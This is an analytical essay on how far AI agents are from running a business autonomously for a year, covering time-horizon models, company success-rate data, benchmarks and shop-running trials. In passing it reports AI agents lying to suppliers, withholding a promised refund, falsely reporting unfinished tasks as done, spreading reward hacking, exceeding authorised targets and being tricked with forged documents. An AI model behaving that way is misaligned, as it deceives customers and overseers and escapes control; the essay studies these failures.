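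Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, proposed the simplest rule in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each successive stretch of a task, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each successive minute. If a task needs every step to go right, and each hour's worth of work carries the same risk, then

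chance of success = 2^(−t ÷ T)

The 50% horizon acts as a half-life. With T = 27 hours, the agent has a 50% chance on a 27-hour task, 25% on a 54-hour task and 12.5% on an 81-hour task. Each hour's worth of work carries a 2.5% risk of failure. To find the 99% horizon, set the chance of success to 0.99 and solve for t:

t = T × log₂(1 ÷ 0.99) = 27 hours × 0.0145 = 0.39 hours, or about 23 minutes

An agent with a 50% chance of finishing a task that takes a skilled person more than three days can therefore finish only tasks of up to 23 minutes with 99% reliability.

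Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible rule to METR's data, the Weibull curve, which engineers use to predict when machine parts will fail. It adds one number, k:

chance of success = 2^(−(t ÷ T)^k)

If k is 1, the Weibull curve is the same as Ord's rule. If k is below 1, the risk of failure is highest at the start and falls as the work goes on. With k = 0.7 and the same 27-hour horizon, the 99% horizon is 27 × 0.0145^(1 ÷ 0.7) = 0.064 hours, or about 4 minutes. But on a task ten times as long as the 27-hour horizon, the agent has about a 3% chance of success under the Weibull curve, compared with 0.1% under Ord's rule.

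METR's logistic curve can be used the same way. With β = 1, close to the value for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it declines even more slowly for long tasks.

| With a 50% horizon of 27 hours | Constant failure rate | Weibull, k = 0.7 | Logistic, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 8.7 hours | 5.3 hours | 6.8 hours |
| 90% horizon | 4.1 hours | 1.8 hours | 3 hours |
| 99% horizon | 23 minutes | 4 minutes | 16 minutes |
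| Success on a 270-hour task | 0.1% | 3% | 9% |

The data don't show which rule is right. When METR held back groups of tasks and predicted their results from the rest, the Weibull curve did about as well as most versions of the logistic, and a logistic with the same slope for every model did best. The curves are close together in the middle, where most of the evidence is, but differ at the two ends. The choice of curve therefore matters to an owner who cares about 99% reliability or a year of work.

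Some evidence casts doubt on Ord's picture of steady random risk. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon was then a little over two hours, passed about a third of the tasks on every attempt, failed about a third on every attempt and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. If attempts at a task were independent and the chance of success depended only on the task's length, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would have been all passes or all failures, but the real share was 83%. Much of the 50% success rate therefore reflects which tasks an agent can do, and less of it reflects luck on a given attempt.

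This can explain a k below 1 without any agent becoming more careful as it works. Suppose half of all tasks suit an agent and half don't. Most of the unsuitable ones fail early, and the long tasks it completes are mostly suitable ones, so the average risk appears to fall. The same mix of tasks also limits what an owner can gain from retrying. If failures were pure chance, two attempts at a task with a 50% success rate would produce at least one success 75% of the time, though someone would still have to tell the good result from the bad one. If the agent always fails the same half of the tasks, a second attempt adds nothing. But an agent that could identify which half it can do would be far more useful than its horizon suggests, because it could decline the rest or pay a specialist to do them.

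### What the models imply for a year's work

Kwa and colleagues count a month of work as 167 hours, so a year is about 2,000. If the year were a single task in which any failure ruined the whole task, today's agents would have no realistic chance. Under Ord's rule, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would succeed about 5 times in 10^23 attempts. The Weibull curve with k = 0.7 gives about one in 1.3 million, and the logistic curve 1.3%. These estimates differ so widely only because they extend the curves to tasks some 70 times longer than the horizon, where METR has no data. To have a 90% chance of finishing such a year, an agent would need a 50% horizon of about 13,000 hours under Ord's rule, nearly 500 times the present one, or about 30,000 hours under the Weibull curve.

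But almost no real year of work is one long task. A shop makes hundreds of largely unrelated decisions and can survive getting many of them wrong. Suppose the year consists of 250 separate jobs, each of which would take a person eight hours. Ord's rule gives the agent an 81% chance of success on each job, so it fails about 46 in the year. The Weibull curve gives it 74%, so it fails about 64. The Weibull curve predicted better results than Ord's rule when the year was one long task, but it predicts worse results here because it puts more of the risk at the start of a task, and the agent now starts 250 of them.

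The agent's chance of keeping the shop open for the year depends on what share of its failures are fatal. If one in 100 would close the shop, the agent has a 63% chance of lasting the year under Ord's rule and 53% under the Weibull curve. For a 90% chance, no more than about one failure in 440 could be fatal under Ord's rule, or one in 600 under the Weibull curve. A time horizon doesn't measure this share. In METR's tests, the scoring program marks a wrong answer as a fail and the attempt ends, but in the shop a wrong answer goes out to a customer or the tax office, and the agent has to notice the mistake itself.

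## Checking the measurements against real jobs and long unattended runs

Most ordinary work is messier than METR's tasks. The companies that build agents use them on such work every day, and in 2026 some began to publish how often the agents succeed. Other researchers have given agents paid freelance projects or left them running for weeks. On this evidence, the tasks agents can finish are much shorter than METR's 27-hour horizon suggests, and the best-documented long trials outside simulations needed people to keep them going.

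### Research tasks inside OpenAI

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether programming agents had succeeded at each task its researchers gave them. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. This left only tasks with results that a classifier can recognise, and agents probably do better on those than on vaguer work.

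Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group. A success rate that includes those tasks would be more than twice the rate for unaided work.

A second report in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), gave figures for unaided work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) sets out the main ones:

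| Time a person would need | Completed unaided, March 2026 | Completed unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Part of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate. OpenAI cautioned that its staff may have changed what they assign to agents, so the figures don't isolate the effect of better models. If staff began assigning more ambitious tasks, their agents improved by more than the table shows. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found such a change among individual users of OpenAI's Codex agent in the first half of 2026. The share who submitted at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold.

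The kind of work matters at least as much as its length. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models and serve them to users. The other 75% includes tasks that succeeded after a person helped, so Udinmwen (2026) goes too far in reporting, in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, that agents failed three-quarters of these coding tasks. Code for serving models is also a specialised kind of software, so "core software engineering" is too broad a description of what the agents stumbled on.

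OpenAI's agents also make few of the choices. In September, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text they produced. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop". The researchers credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, the company's main model of September, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would remain better than the agents at coming up with ideas.

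### Code changes at Google and freelance projects

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI has automated some parts of the company's AI research while people remain involved. Decrypt, a technology news site, reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it, even though AI wrote most of Google's production code. An agent can write nearly all the code for a change and still need an engineer to notice partway through that it is solving the wrong problem.

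Google's 88% isn't directly comparable to OpenAI's 46%. It counts changes in which a person took part, and some of those might have turned out well without help. A company may also require human involvement in work that its agents could do alone. The 88% is therefore better evidence of how companies use agents than of the limits of what agents can do.

Freelance work is a cleaner test of competence because the client wants only the finished product. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* from 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, including product designs, animations, architectural plans and data analysis. The median project had taken the freelancer 11.5 hours. An agent gets the same brief and files, and it passes if human judges decide that a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the freelancer's.

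In October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

METR's logistic curve can turn these percentages into a rough horizon. If β = 1, the horizon equals the length of the task multiplied by the odds of success. Fable 5.2's odds are 0.413 ÷ 0.587 = 0.70, so its horizon on freelance projects is about 0.70 × 11.5, or 8 hours, less than a third of METR's 27 hours. But the odds rose 27-fold in just over a year, doubling about every 2.6 months, which is faster than the 3.6 months METR measured. The estimate is crude because it treats every project as if it were the median length, and the true horizon could easily be half or twice as long.

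An index of finished projects leaves out much of a freelancer's job. Someone else has already chosen the project, written the brief and gathered the files, so the agent doesn't have to find clients, ask what they meant or decide whether a project is worth taking. An agent running a shop would have to do the equivalent of all three.

### The dispute over benchmark horizons

The company data started an argument about METR's chart. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared the tasks that agents complete with 80% success inside OpenAI and Google with the tasks they should complete according to benchmarks. To make the predictions, he converted a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into a METR time horizon. The ECI combines many benchmark scores into one number.

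The predicted horizon for the models that the companies actually used was 33 times the one Naam found at OpenAI and 41 times the one at Google. The prediction for the most capable models available anywhere on 1 September was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's horizon and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam also found that the gap was widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. *AI 2027*, an influential 2025 scenario in which AI research soon automates itself, overestimated the companies' horizons by a factor of more than 100.

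The table of OpenAI's results allows a rough check that doesn't involve the index. Take 2.8 hours and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two groups, counting in doublings, and find the logistic curve that passes through both success rates:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| β (how quickly success falls with length) | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

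The October figure of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12. The calculation also supports his point about slow growth, but only for the 80% horizon, which hardly moved in seven months. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold over the same period, doubling every five months. Agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. The 80% estimates are uncertain, because the curve is drawn through only two points and the 80% horizon lies far outside the range of the data. Rounding in the published percentages alone could put the October figure anywhere from 12 to 21 minutes.

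Naam lists three objections to his argument: that the ECI may be a poor measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies he has data for, and that some of the tasks may have been impossible.

The choice of index matters most for Naam's largest ratios. A 26.7-hour horizon at 80% success is far longer than anything METR has reported for public models, since METR's 27-hour figure is for 50% success. Applying the three curves in the previous section to that figure gives an 80% horizon of between 5.3 and 8.7 hours, which is 26 to 43 times his 12 minutes for OpenAI. Without the index, the ratio of 133 no longer holds, but the ratio of about 33 still does.

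Anthropic's models do seem to be ahead, but by less than the 33-fold gap in horizons suggests. If horizons double every 3.6 months, that gap is a lead of 18 months. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5.2's odds of success are about 2.6 times those of GPT-6 Astra, which is a lead of about five months at the same rate. On Anthropic's own published measure of automation, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that the highest level of automation on Anthropic's chart, which seems to mean full autonomy on a task, is still at 0%.

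Outsiders can't rule out a bigger lead. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an assessment in which METR found Anthropic's models improving at roughly twice their earlier rate. But Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Naam reasonably asks Anthropic to publish data as detailed as OpenAI's.

The objection about impossible tasks is a reasonable one, because such tasks can greatly shorten a measured 80% horizon. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault that lies in someone else's system, or to find an improvement that doesn't exist, and the inevitable failure counts against the agent. If one task in five were impossible, even a perfect agent would only just reach 80%, and its measured 80% horizon would be close to zero. Removing that many tasks from OpenAI's October data raises the success rates to 57.5%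 and 43.8%, and the same calculation then gives an 80% horizon of 44 minutes instead of 16. Naam's ratio of 33 would fall to about 12. One in five is only an illustration, because OpenAI's headline figures don't include the share of impossible tasks, but it shows that an 80% horizon measured on unfiltered requests depends as much on which requests are included as on the agent's ability.

The gap may also depend on whose hours are counted. METR times newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as insiders in one comparison. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, who know the code well, they may do in one hour what takes METR's newcomers many. At 50% success, METR's 27 hours is about 12 times the 2.2 hours calculated for OpenAI, which is well within that range. The two sets of measurements might then reflect the same agent abilities and differ only in how long the work takes a person.

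Naam is right that METR's hours don't show how long an assignment a business can leave to an agent unsupervised. His data support that point much better than they support the claim that progress has been slow. At 50% success, OpenAI's own figures have grown almost as fast as METR's, and success on freelance projects has grown faster. The lack of progress at 80% success matters more for autonomy, because an unsupervised agent needs to be dependable on the small jobs that make up most of its work.

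### Running a shop

*Project Vend* (2025) describes Anthropic's test of the job used as an example in the earlier sections. A Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in the spring of 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by text message. Staff from Andon Labs, a start-up that tests agents, filled the shelves and did the other physical work.

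The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to less than $800. The largest drop came after Claudius bought metal cubes, which it then sold at a loss. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sold online for $15, but Claudius didn't take the offer. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. An employee pointed out that discounts for Anthropic staff made little sense when almost every customer worked there. Claudius agreed and announced an end to the discounts, but was offering them again within days.

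That last failure is directly relevant to the fourth condition for full autonomy. Claudius could produce a sensible plan after someone explained the problem, but it didn't reliably apply the lesson the following week.

The second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, went better. Anthropic used newer models, gave the agent records of what each item had cost, and required it to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. The shop largely stopped having weeks when it lost money on sales. Much of the improvement came from these procedures, which people had designed after watching the first version fail. The agent was still easy to lead into mistakes. It was ready to make a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price until a staff member told it that American law has banned such onion contracts since 1958. It also proposed hiring a security guard for less than the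 minimum wage.

Customers who were trying to trick the agent did more damage. Joanna Stern (2025) reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that a version installed in the newspaper's office ended up more than $1,000 in debt. Journalists persuaded it to give away its stock, including a PlayStation, partly by showing it forged documents about the company's board. People would also try to trick a real shop's agent once they learned that an agent was running it.

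Simulations allow longer trials without human help. In the original *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs gave agents $500 and a simulated vending machine, and charged them $2 a day. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average net worth of about $2,200, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. But every model collapsed in some runs. Typically the agent misread a delivery date, concluded that the goods had gone missing and never returned to selling. In one run, the agent tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a crime. These breakdowns did not coincide with the context window filling up, so a bigger window alone would not have prevented them.

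Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* simulates a year of running a vending machine business, with suppliers who overcharge or go out of business. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would make about $63,000. The agent kept the business running for the full year, which no model in the first version did consistently. But some of its methods would be a problem in a real company. It promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, and it lied to suppliers to get lower prices.

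Developers have released much stronger models since then, so these agents' earnings are a poor guide to what the best agents could earn now. The failures are still informative because they shifted from incompetence towards dishonesty as the models improved. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost track of its deliveries, while Opus 4.6 understood its business well enough to see that not paying a refund would leave it with a higher balance, the only thing the simulation scored.

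### Two weeks with email and a computer of their own

*Agents of Chaos*, the February 2026 study that placed its agents at Mirsky's L2, shows how much help such agents received outside a simulation. Six agents ran around the clock for two weeks, four on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, email and a chat service, and could edit any file in its workspace, including its own instructions. Twenty researchers talked to them, and many tried to make them misbehave.

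The scaffold, a free program called OpenClaw, gave the agents two ways to act without a message from a person. Every 30 minutes it prompted the model to work through a checklist, and it could also start tasks at set times. An agent with a long project could have written its next steps into the checklist and carried on for days. The agents almost never did this, and instead asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when an owner had told them to act autonomously.

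People also started most of the agents' work and often had to step in when something failed. Researchers installed missing software, helped with the email accounts and restarted scheduled tasks that had failed to run. Bugs in OpenClaw caused some of this, and its developers partly fixed them during the study. But the agents still didn't plan ahead on their own after the repairs, so the bugs don't fully explain their passivity. One agent did set up an email service by itself, comparing providers and correcting its own wrong assumptions over several hours, so a capable model can sometimes finish the kind of job that usually stopped the others.

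The most serious failures were false reports. In several cases, an agent said it had finished a task when the state of the computer showed it had not. One agent that was asked to keep a secret had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its own email program without checking whether the information was gone. Other agents obeyed strangers, gave away private information or used up computing resources in endless loops. An owner who relied on the agents' reports would have missed some of this damage.

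The study doesn't give a failure rate, because it was looking for weaknesses, and one example is enough to prove one exists. It also describes failed attacks, such as an attempt to get an agent to help fake an email's sender. The study is useful here because it counts human help that benchmarks usually exclude. A benchmark starts after someone has installed the tools and opened the accounts, but an agent working alone for a year would face new software and expired passwords every few weeks.

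### Cheating that spreads between agents

One remedy for false reports is to have agents check one another. For example, a shop could use one agent to buy stock and another to audit the accounts. This works only if the second agent stays honest when the first one doesn't. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) tests whether that happens. Reward hacking means getting a good score by a trick instead of doing the work.

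Vaid ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents, and registered the plans in advance. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, which suggests that seeing the cheat mattered more than seeing it accepted. The agents also went on to cheat on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

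These controlled experiments measured how many agents cheated, not how much money they earned over months of running a business. They still undermine the assumption, used in the calculation in the test for full autonomy, that mistakes are independent. If one agent's shortcut spreads to the agents around it, a company with ten agents has much less protection than ten independent checks would give. Keeping the auditor from seeing how the other agents work might help, but the auditor would then know less about what it was auditing.

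### Today's agents against the five conditions

The table shows how the agents of late 2026 do on the test described earlier. "Partly" means agents do it in some settings, but not reliably enough to manage without a person.

| Condition | Evidence in favour | Evidence against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works for a year without rescue | Opus 4.6 survived a simulated year | Project Vend and *Agents of Chaos* lasted weeks or months and relied on people | No |
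| Chooses its own sub-goals and next projects | Agents plan the steps of long tasks, and Codex contributed research insights at OpenAI | Planning is a minimal part of agents' work at OpenAI, and agents told to act alone asked for instructions | Partly |
| Notices and repairs its errors and knows its limits | Agents often fix failed steps within a task | False reports of success, and cheating that spreads between agents | Partly for repairing errors, no for knowing limits |
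| Learns from its work | Agents keep notes and can look them up later | Claudius went back to discounts it had agreed to stop | Partly, through notes |
| Pays for its own upkeep by lawful means | Project Vend's second phase mostly stopped selling at a loss | Simulated profits involved deceit, and people paid for the computing | No |

The first conclusion is the most certain. A single successful year would overturn it, but the real trials had so many interventions that none came close to one. The conclusion about learning is less certain because Claudius used a model from early 2025, and later scaffolds manage notes better.

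The other conditions depend most on the third, because an agent that records a failed job as finished has no reason to look for help or change its methods.

On the last condition, Opus 4.6's simulated profit of about $7,500 a year is roughly $20 a day. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agent work a day at list prices, while the average researcher's agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days. Dividing the median dollar figure by the average hours gives about $50 an hour, so $20 would pay for less than half an hour of that work a day. Running a vending machine takes far less thought than AI research, and the same work gets cheaper every year, so the comparison suggests that margins would be narrow but doesn't prove that an agent can't support itself.

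Some successes also don't count, because the agent must use lawful means. In 2026, METR and Anthropic both found that agents under test had gained access to outside systems and resources without authorisation.

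## Identifying the inventions still missing

An agent may fall short of full autonomy because its developer used an old model or a buggy scaffold, which the next release may fix, or because it needs something that nobody knows how to build yet. The main candidates for these missing inventions are ways for an agent to learn on the job, exercise judgement when results are slow or unclear, recognise its own errors, and act in the physical world.

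### Learning on the job

In principle, an agent could learn by updating its parameters as it works, but training on new material tends to damage old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Researchers noticed it in 1989, according to *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of whether agents improve with experience.

A model with two parameters is enough to show the cause. Suppose a shop forecasts its ice cream sales with this formula:

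boxes sold = a × weekend + b × sunshine

The model forecasts sales as a × weekend + b × sunshine, where weekend and sunshine are each either 1 or 0. Training on sunny weekends, when the shop sells 20 boxes, has set a = 10 and b = 10. The shop then trains the model only on cloudy weekends, when it sells 16. Sunshine is 0 throughout the new data, so training changes only a, which rises to 16. The forecast for cloudy weekends is now right, but the forecast for sunny ones has risen from 20 to 26. Setting a = 16 and b = 4 would get both right, but training on the new data alone can't change b. In a large model, each parameter contributes to many skills, so training on one company's invoices could make the model worse at something unrelated.

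Mixing some sunny weekends into the new training would have fixed the forecast. This method, called replay, is one of several that researchers studied for larger networks in 2016 and 2017. Other methods penalise changes to the parameters that matter most for old skills, or add new parameters for each task. A more recent approach keeps the main model fixed and trains only a small set of extra parameters. A provider could then serve everyone with one shared model and store a small add-on for each customer.

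How much a model forgets also depends on where its training examples come from. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) reports that training on examples from another source tends to pull a model far from its earlier behaviour. Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts causes less forgetting, probably because those attempts are already close to its usual output.

Most agents on sale still keep their parameters fixed and rely on text instead. The simplest substitute for learning is a longer context window. If an agent adds 1,000 tokens a minute, a million-token window holds about 17 hours of work, and a year of continuous work would fill more than 500 such windows. Models also don't always make good use of a long history. In Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a test based on a board game, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points better when the scaffold summarised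 its history at 250,000 tokens instead of letting it nearly fill the window, though Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points worse.

Another substitute is to move old material out of the context window and search for it later, but the agent has to know when to search. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents*, looked inside a small Qwen model for a signal that it needed earlier evidence. They trained a simple formula to detect this need from the model's internal values just before each action. Given one moment when the agent needed earlier evidence and one when it didn't, the formula scored the first higher about 77% of the time, compared with 55% for a formula that used only the length of the history and the number of turns. A scaffold could use this signal to trigger a search. However, the result depends on the accuracy of another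 language model, which labelled the moments when evidence was needed.

OpenAI has built a simpler version into Codex. Repeated summaries can lose details such as why a fix failed, so Codex can now keep notes from one context window to the next and search earlier windows for anything the notes left out.

Keeping notes can improve an agent's performance. *Learning on the Job* (2026) gave an agent with fixed parameters an external memory of past results and corrections. With the Mistral Large model, the agent succeeded 2.6 times as often on a single try as one that searched an unchanging collection of documents. The memory also helped solve 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks. But the agent learned from outside verdicts and corrections, and a shop agent working alone would often have to judge for itself whether it had succeeded.

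*Continual Learning Exam* has a harder setting. It contains 120 tasks, each with five linked assignments from one job. In one task, an agent compares an old processor design with the latest version, diagnoses a faulty counter, transfers the repairs to the old design, checks its security and writes a notice for customers. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, had two tries at each assignment, with feedback after a failure. It passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished all five in 23.3% of the tasks.

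These scores don't establish a failure to learn, because a failed assignment ends the task and the later assignments count as failures too. An agent with a constant 75% chance of passing each assignment would finish all five 24% of the time and get credit for 46% of the total on average, almost exactly what Claude Code achieved. The later assignments are also harder by design, so an agent with a constant pass rate might still be learning.

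EBR-bench measures learning more directly, by testing whether agents score higher after practice. An agent plays the opening part of a board game ten times and takes notes. Its score, out of 21 objectives, is the better of its last two attempts. Epoch AI compares this with a separate run of only two attempts. In July, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported no improvement even over 30 attempts. The agents rarely tried new strategies and kept taking avoidable damage.

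That finding held for only a few months. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 met five more objectives in one setting after practice, and other leading models met two or three more. Ou then reported in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon improved almost as much as people do. However, the test's rules never change, and ten attempts would take an experienced person only 20 to 40 hours. An outside audit of the test's first version found that agents' notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant anecdotes. Such flaws would probably do more harm to an agent working for a year than to one working for a week.

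Some skills are also hard to write down. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, raised this objection in a 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He compared using notes to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written instructions.

To close this gap, an agent that has worked in a shop for six months would have to outperform a new copy of the same model by about as much as experienced staff outperform newcomers, without losing any of the skills it started with.

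### Judgement when results are slow or unclear

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and the training software makes the better attempts more likely. A common version gives each attempt a weight:

weight = score − average score of the group

If two of eight attempts at a mathematics problem succeed, the average score is 0.25. The successful attempts get a weight of 0.75 and the failed ones −0.25, so the software makes attempts like the successful ones more likely and attempts like the failed ones less likely. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. The method therefore needs a reliable score and many attempts, both of which are easy to get when a program can check the answers.

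A shop gives an agent far less to learn from. Suppose a better way of choosing stock would add $100 to monthly profit, but profit typically varies by $1,000 a month for other reasons. If the agent tries the old and new methods for n months each, the uncertainty in the difference is

1,000 × √(2 ÷ n) dollars

Reducing this to $50, half the size of the effect, takes 800 months with each method. A company with 1,600 similar shops could run the comparison in one month, so a developer with many agents could learn things that no single shopkeeper could. But a decision such as whether to open a website rarely arises in 1,600 similar cases, and a year-end profit doesn't show which of the year's thousands of decisions caused it.

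Developers work around this with simulations, human ratings and AI judges that grade work against a checklist. Each replaces the real goal with something easier to score, and the model may learn to pursue the score instead of the goal, as Opus 4.6 did when it withheld a refund in the vending machine simulation.

Progress has been fastest where results are easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures in April and found strong evidence of a speed-up in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. The fourth, which allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no speed-up, though it had only about a year of data from before the change.

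AI models also fall short on real office work. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) described in *The Epoch Brief* giving six models 11 tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. They concluded that AI could "not yet" automate the organisation. Hong (2026) later tested newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. METR's judgement tasks gave much the same result.

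The models are improving at this work, though. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests commercial models, runs them on simulated projects that span several weeks and include thousands of files. GPT-6 Astra scored about 90 points higher than its predecessor on a rating scale like the one used for chess players. By the usual chess formula, it would win about 63% of direct comparisons with that predecessor.

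A convincing sign that the gap had closed would be an agent that chose products or research projects before anyone knew how they would turn out, and whose choices did better after a year than those of experienced people. The test would have to be in a field where the model had no scored practice.

### Recognising errors and limits

The way developers score models can discourage them from admitting ignorance. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, a guess can never do worse than an admission. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs c points. A guess with a probability p of being right then earns p − c × (1 − p) on average, which is positive only if

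p > c ÷ (1 + c)

With a penalty of 3 points, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. If a wrong tax return costs a shop 99 times as much as a right one saves, the agent should be more than 99% sure before filing it without an accountant.

Newer models guess less when they don't know the answer. Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it doesn't answer correctly. That rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra also answered slightly more questions correctly, so it didn't improve just by refusing more often. But it still guesses wrong on about half of what it doesn't know, which leaves it far from meeting the 99% standard for tax returns.

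An agent cannot complete some tasks because it lacks permission. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will attack systems outside its assignment. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while Astra never did. That is a large improvement in respecting one kind of limit, measured by a test that OpenAI designed after a known incident.

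Noticing a mistake during a long task is different from answering a factual question. The same model usually does the work and judges whether it is finished, so one misunderstanding can affect both the work and the judgment. If the agent then writes "done" in its notes, it treats the faulty work as finished from then on.

An agent would need to pass a test before an owner could rely on its reports. It would attempt several thousand long jobs, some of them impossible, and an independent checker would inspect the results. At least 99% of its reports of success should be correct. It should also decline or hire help for most of the jobs it would otherwise fail, but it could not pass by declining every job.

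### Whether a better scaffold can replace a better model

A scaffold can separate doing the work from checking it. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests one with three roles, normally all played by the same model. A manager keeps a list of what remains to be done and assigns one piece at a time, but can't operate the computer. An executor does that piece with a fresh context window. An auditor then inspects the result without being able to change it. The auditor sees the executor's report but not the steps behind it. Only what the auditor has confirmed goes on the manager's list as completed.

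| Test of Qwen 3.7-Plus | Without the scaffold | With the scaffold | Change in tokens used | Same conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, desktop work | 2.8% | 8.3% | 3.6 times the output tokens | No |
| WeaveBench, desktop and command-line work | 51.8% | 80.7% | 2.3 times the total | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, command-line work | 69.7% | 77.2% | 24% fewer in total | Yes |

The tripling on OSWorld 2.0 is the most striking result but also the weakest evidence. The number of completed tasks rose from three to nine, out of 108 tasks that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. The lower score is from the benchmark's official run, in which the model took one action at a time on the screen. With the new scaffold, the model could also use typed commands, which may explain some of the gain.

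Average output rose from 28,900 to 104,000 tokens per task, but output per completed task rose only from about 1.04 million to 1.25 million because more tasks succeeded. Using a better model made a bigger difference than adding the new scaffold. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 18.5% of the tasks without the scaffold, taking one action at a time.

WeaveBench gives a fairer comparison, and it shows a large gain. One task required changing a document's headings through the word processor's menus. Without the scaffold, the model edited the underlying file directly, stopped when the headings looked right, and scored zero. With the scaffold, the model used the menus, the auditor checked all 15 headings, and the score was 0.89 out of 1. On 17 game-related tasks, Qwen averaged 0.733 with the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4.7, a generally stronger model, averaged 0.680 without it.

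A better scaffold can substitute for a better model when the main difficulty is keeping track of the work. Better scaffolding helped much less when a task depended on a single ability, such as mathematics or vision. Ma and colleagues write that auditing "cannot supply a capability that the model does not possess".

The performance of strong models also depends on how the scaffold handles their history. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a test made of small games whose rules and goals the player must discover. At its highest effort, Astra scored 62.7% when the scaffold kept only the notes the model had chosen to write, and 98.6% when the scaffold also preserved the model's private reasoning between requests. The lower score alone might have suggested that the model lacked some ability, when the scaffold was discarding information it needed.

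### Physical action

A robot needs to plan, remember where things are, and control its movements. Language models are best suited to planning. Control is harder for them because the robot can keep moving while the model computes a response. If the response takes two seconds, an arm moving at half a metre per second travels a metre before it arrives. Developers therefore often use a large model to choose the next step and a smaller, faster model to control the motors.

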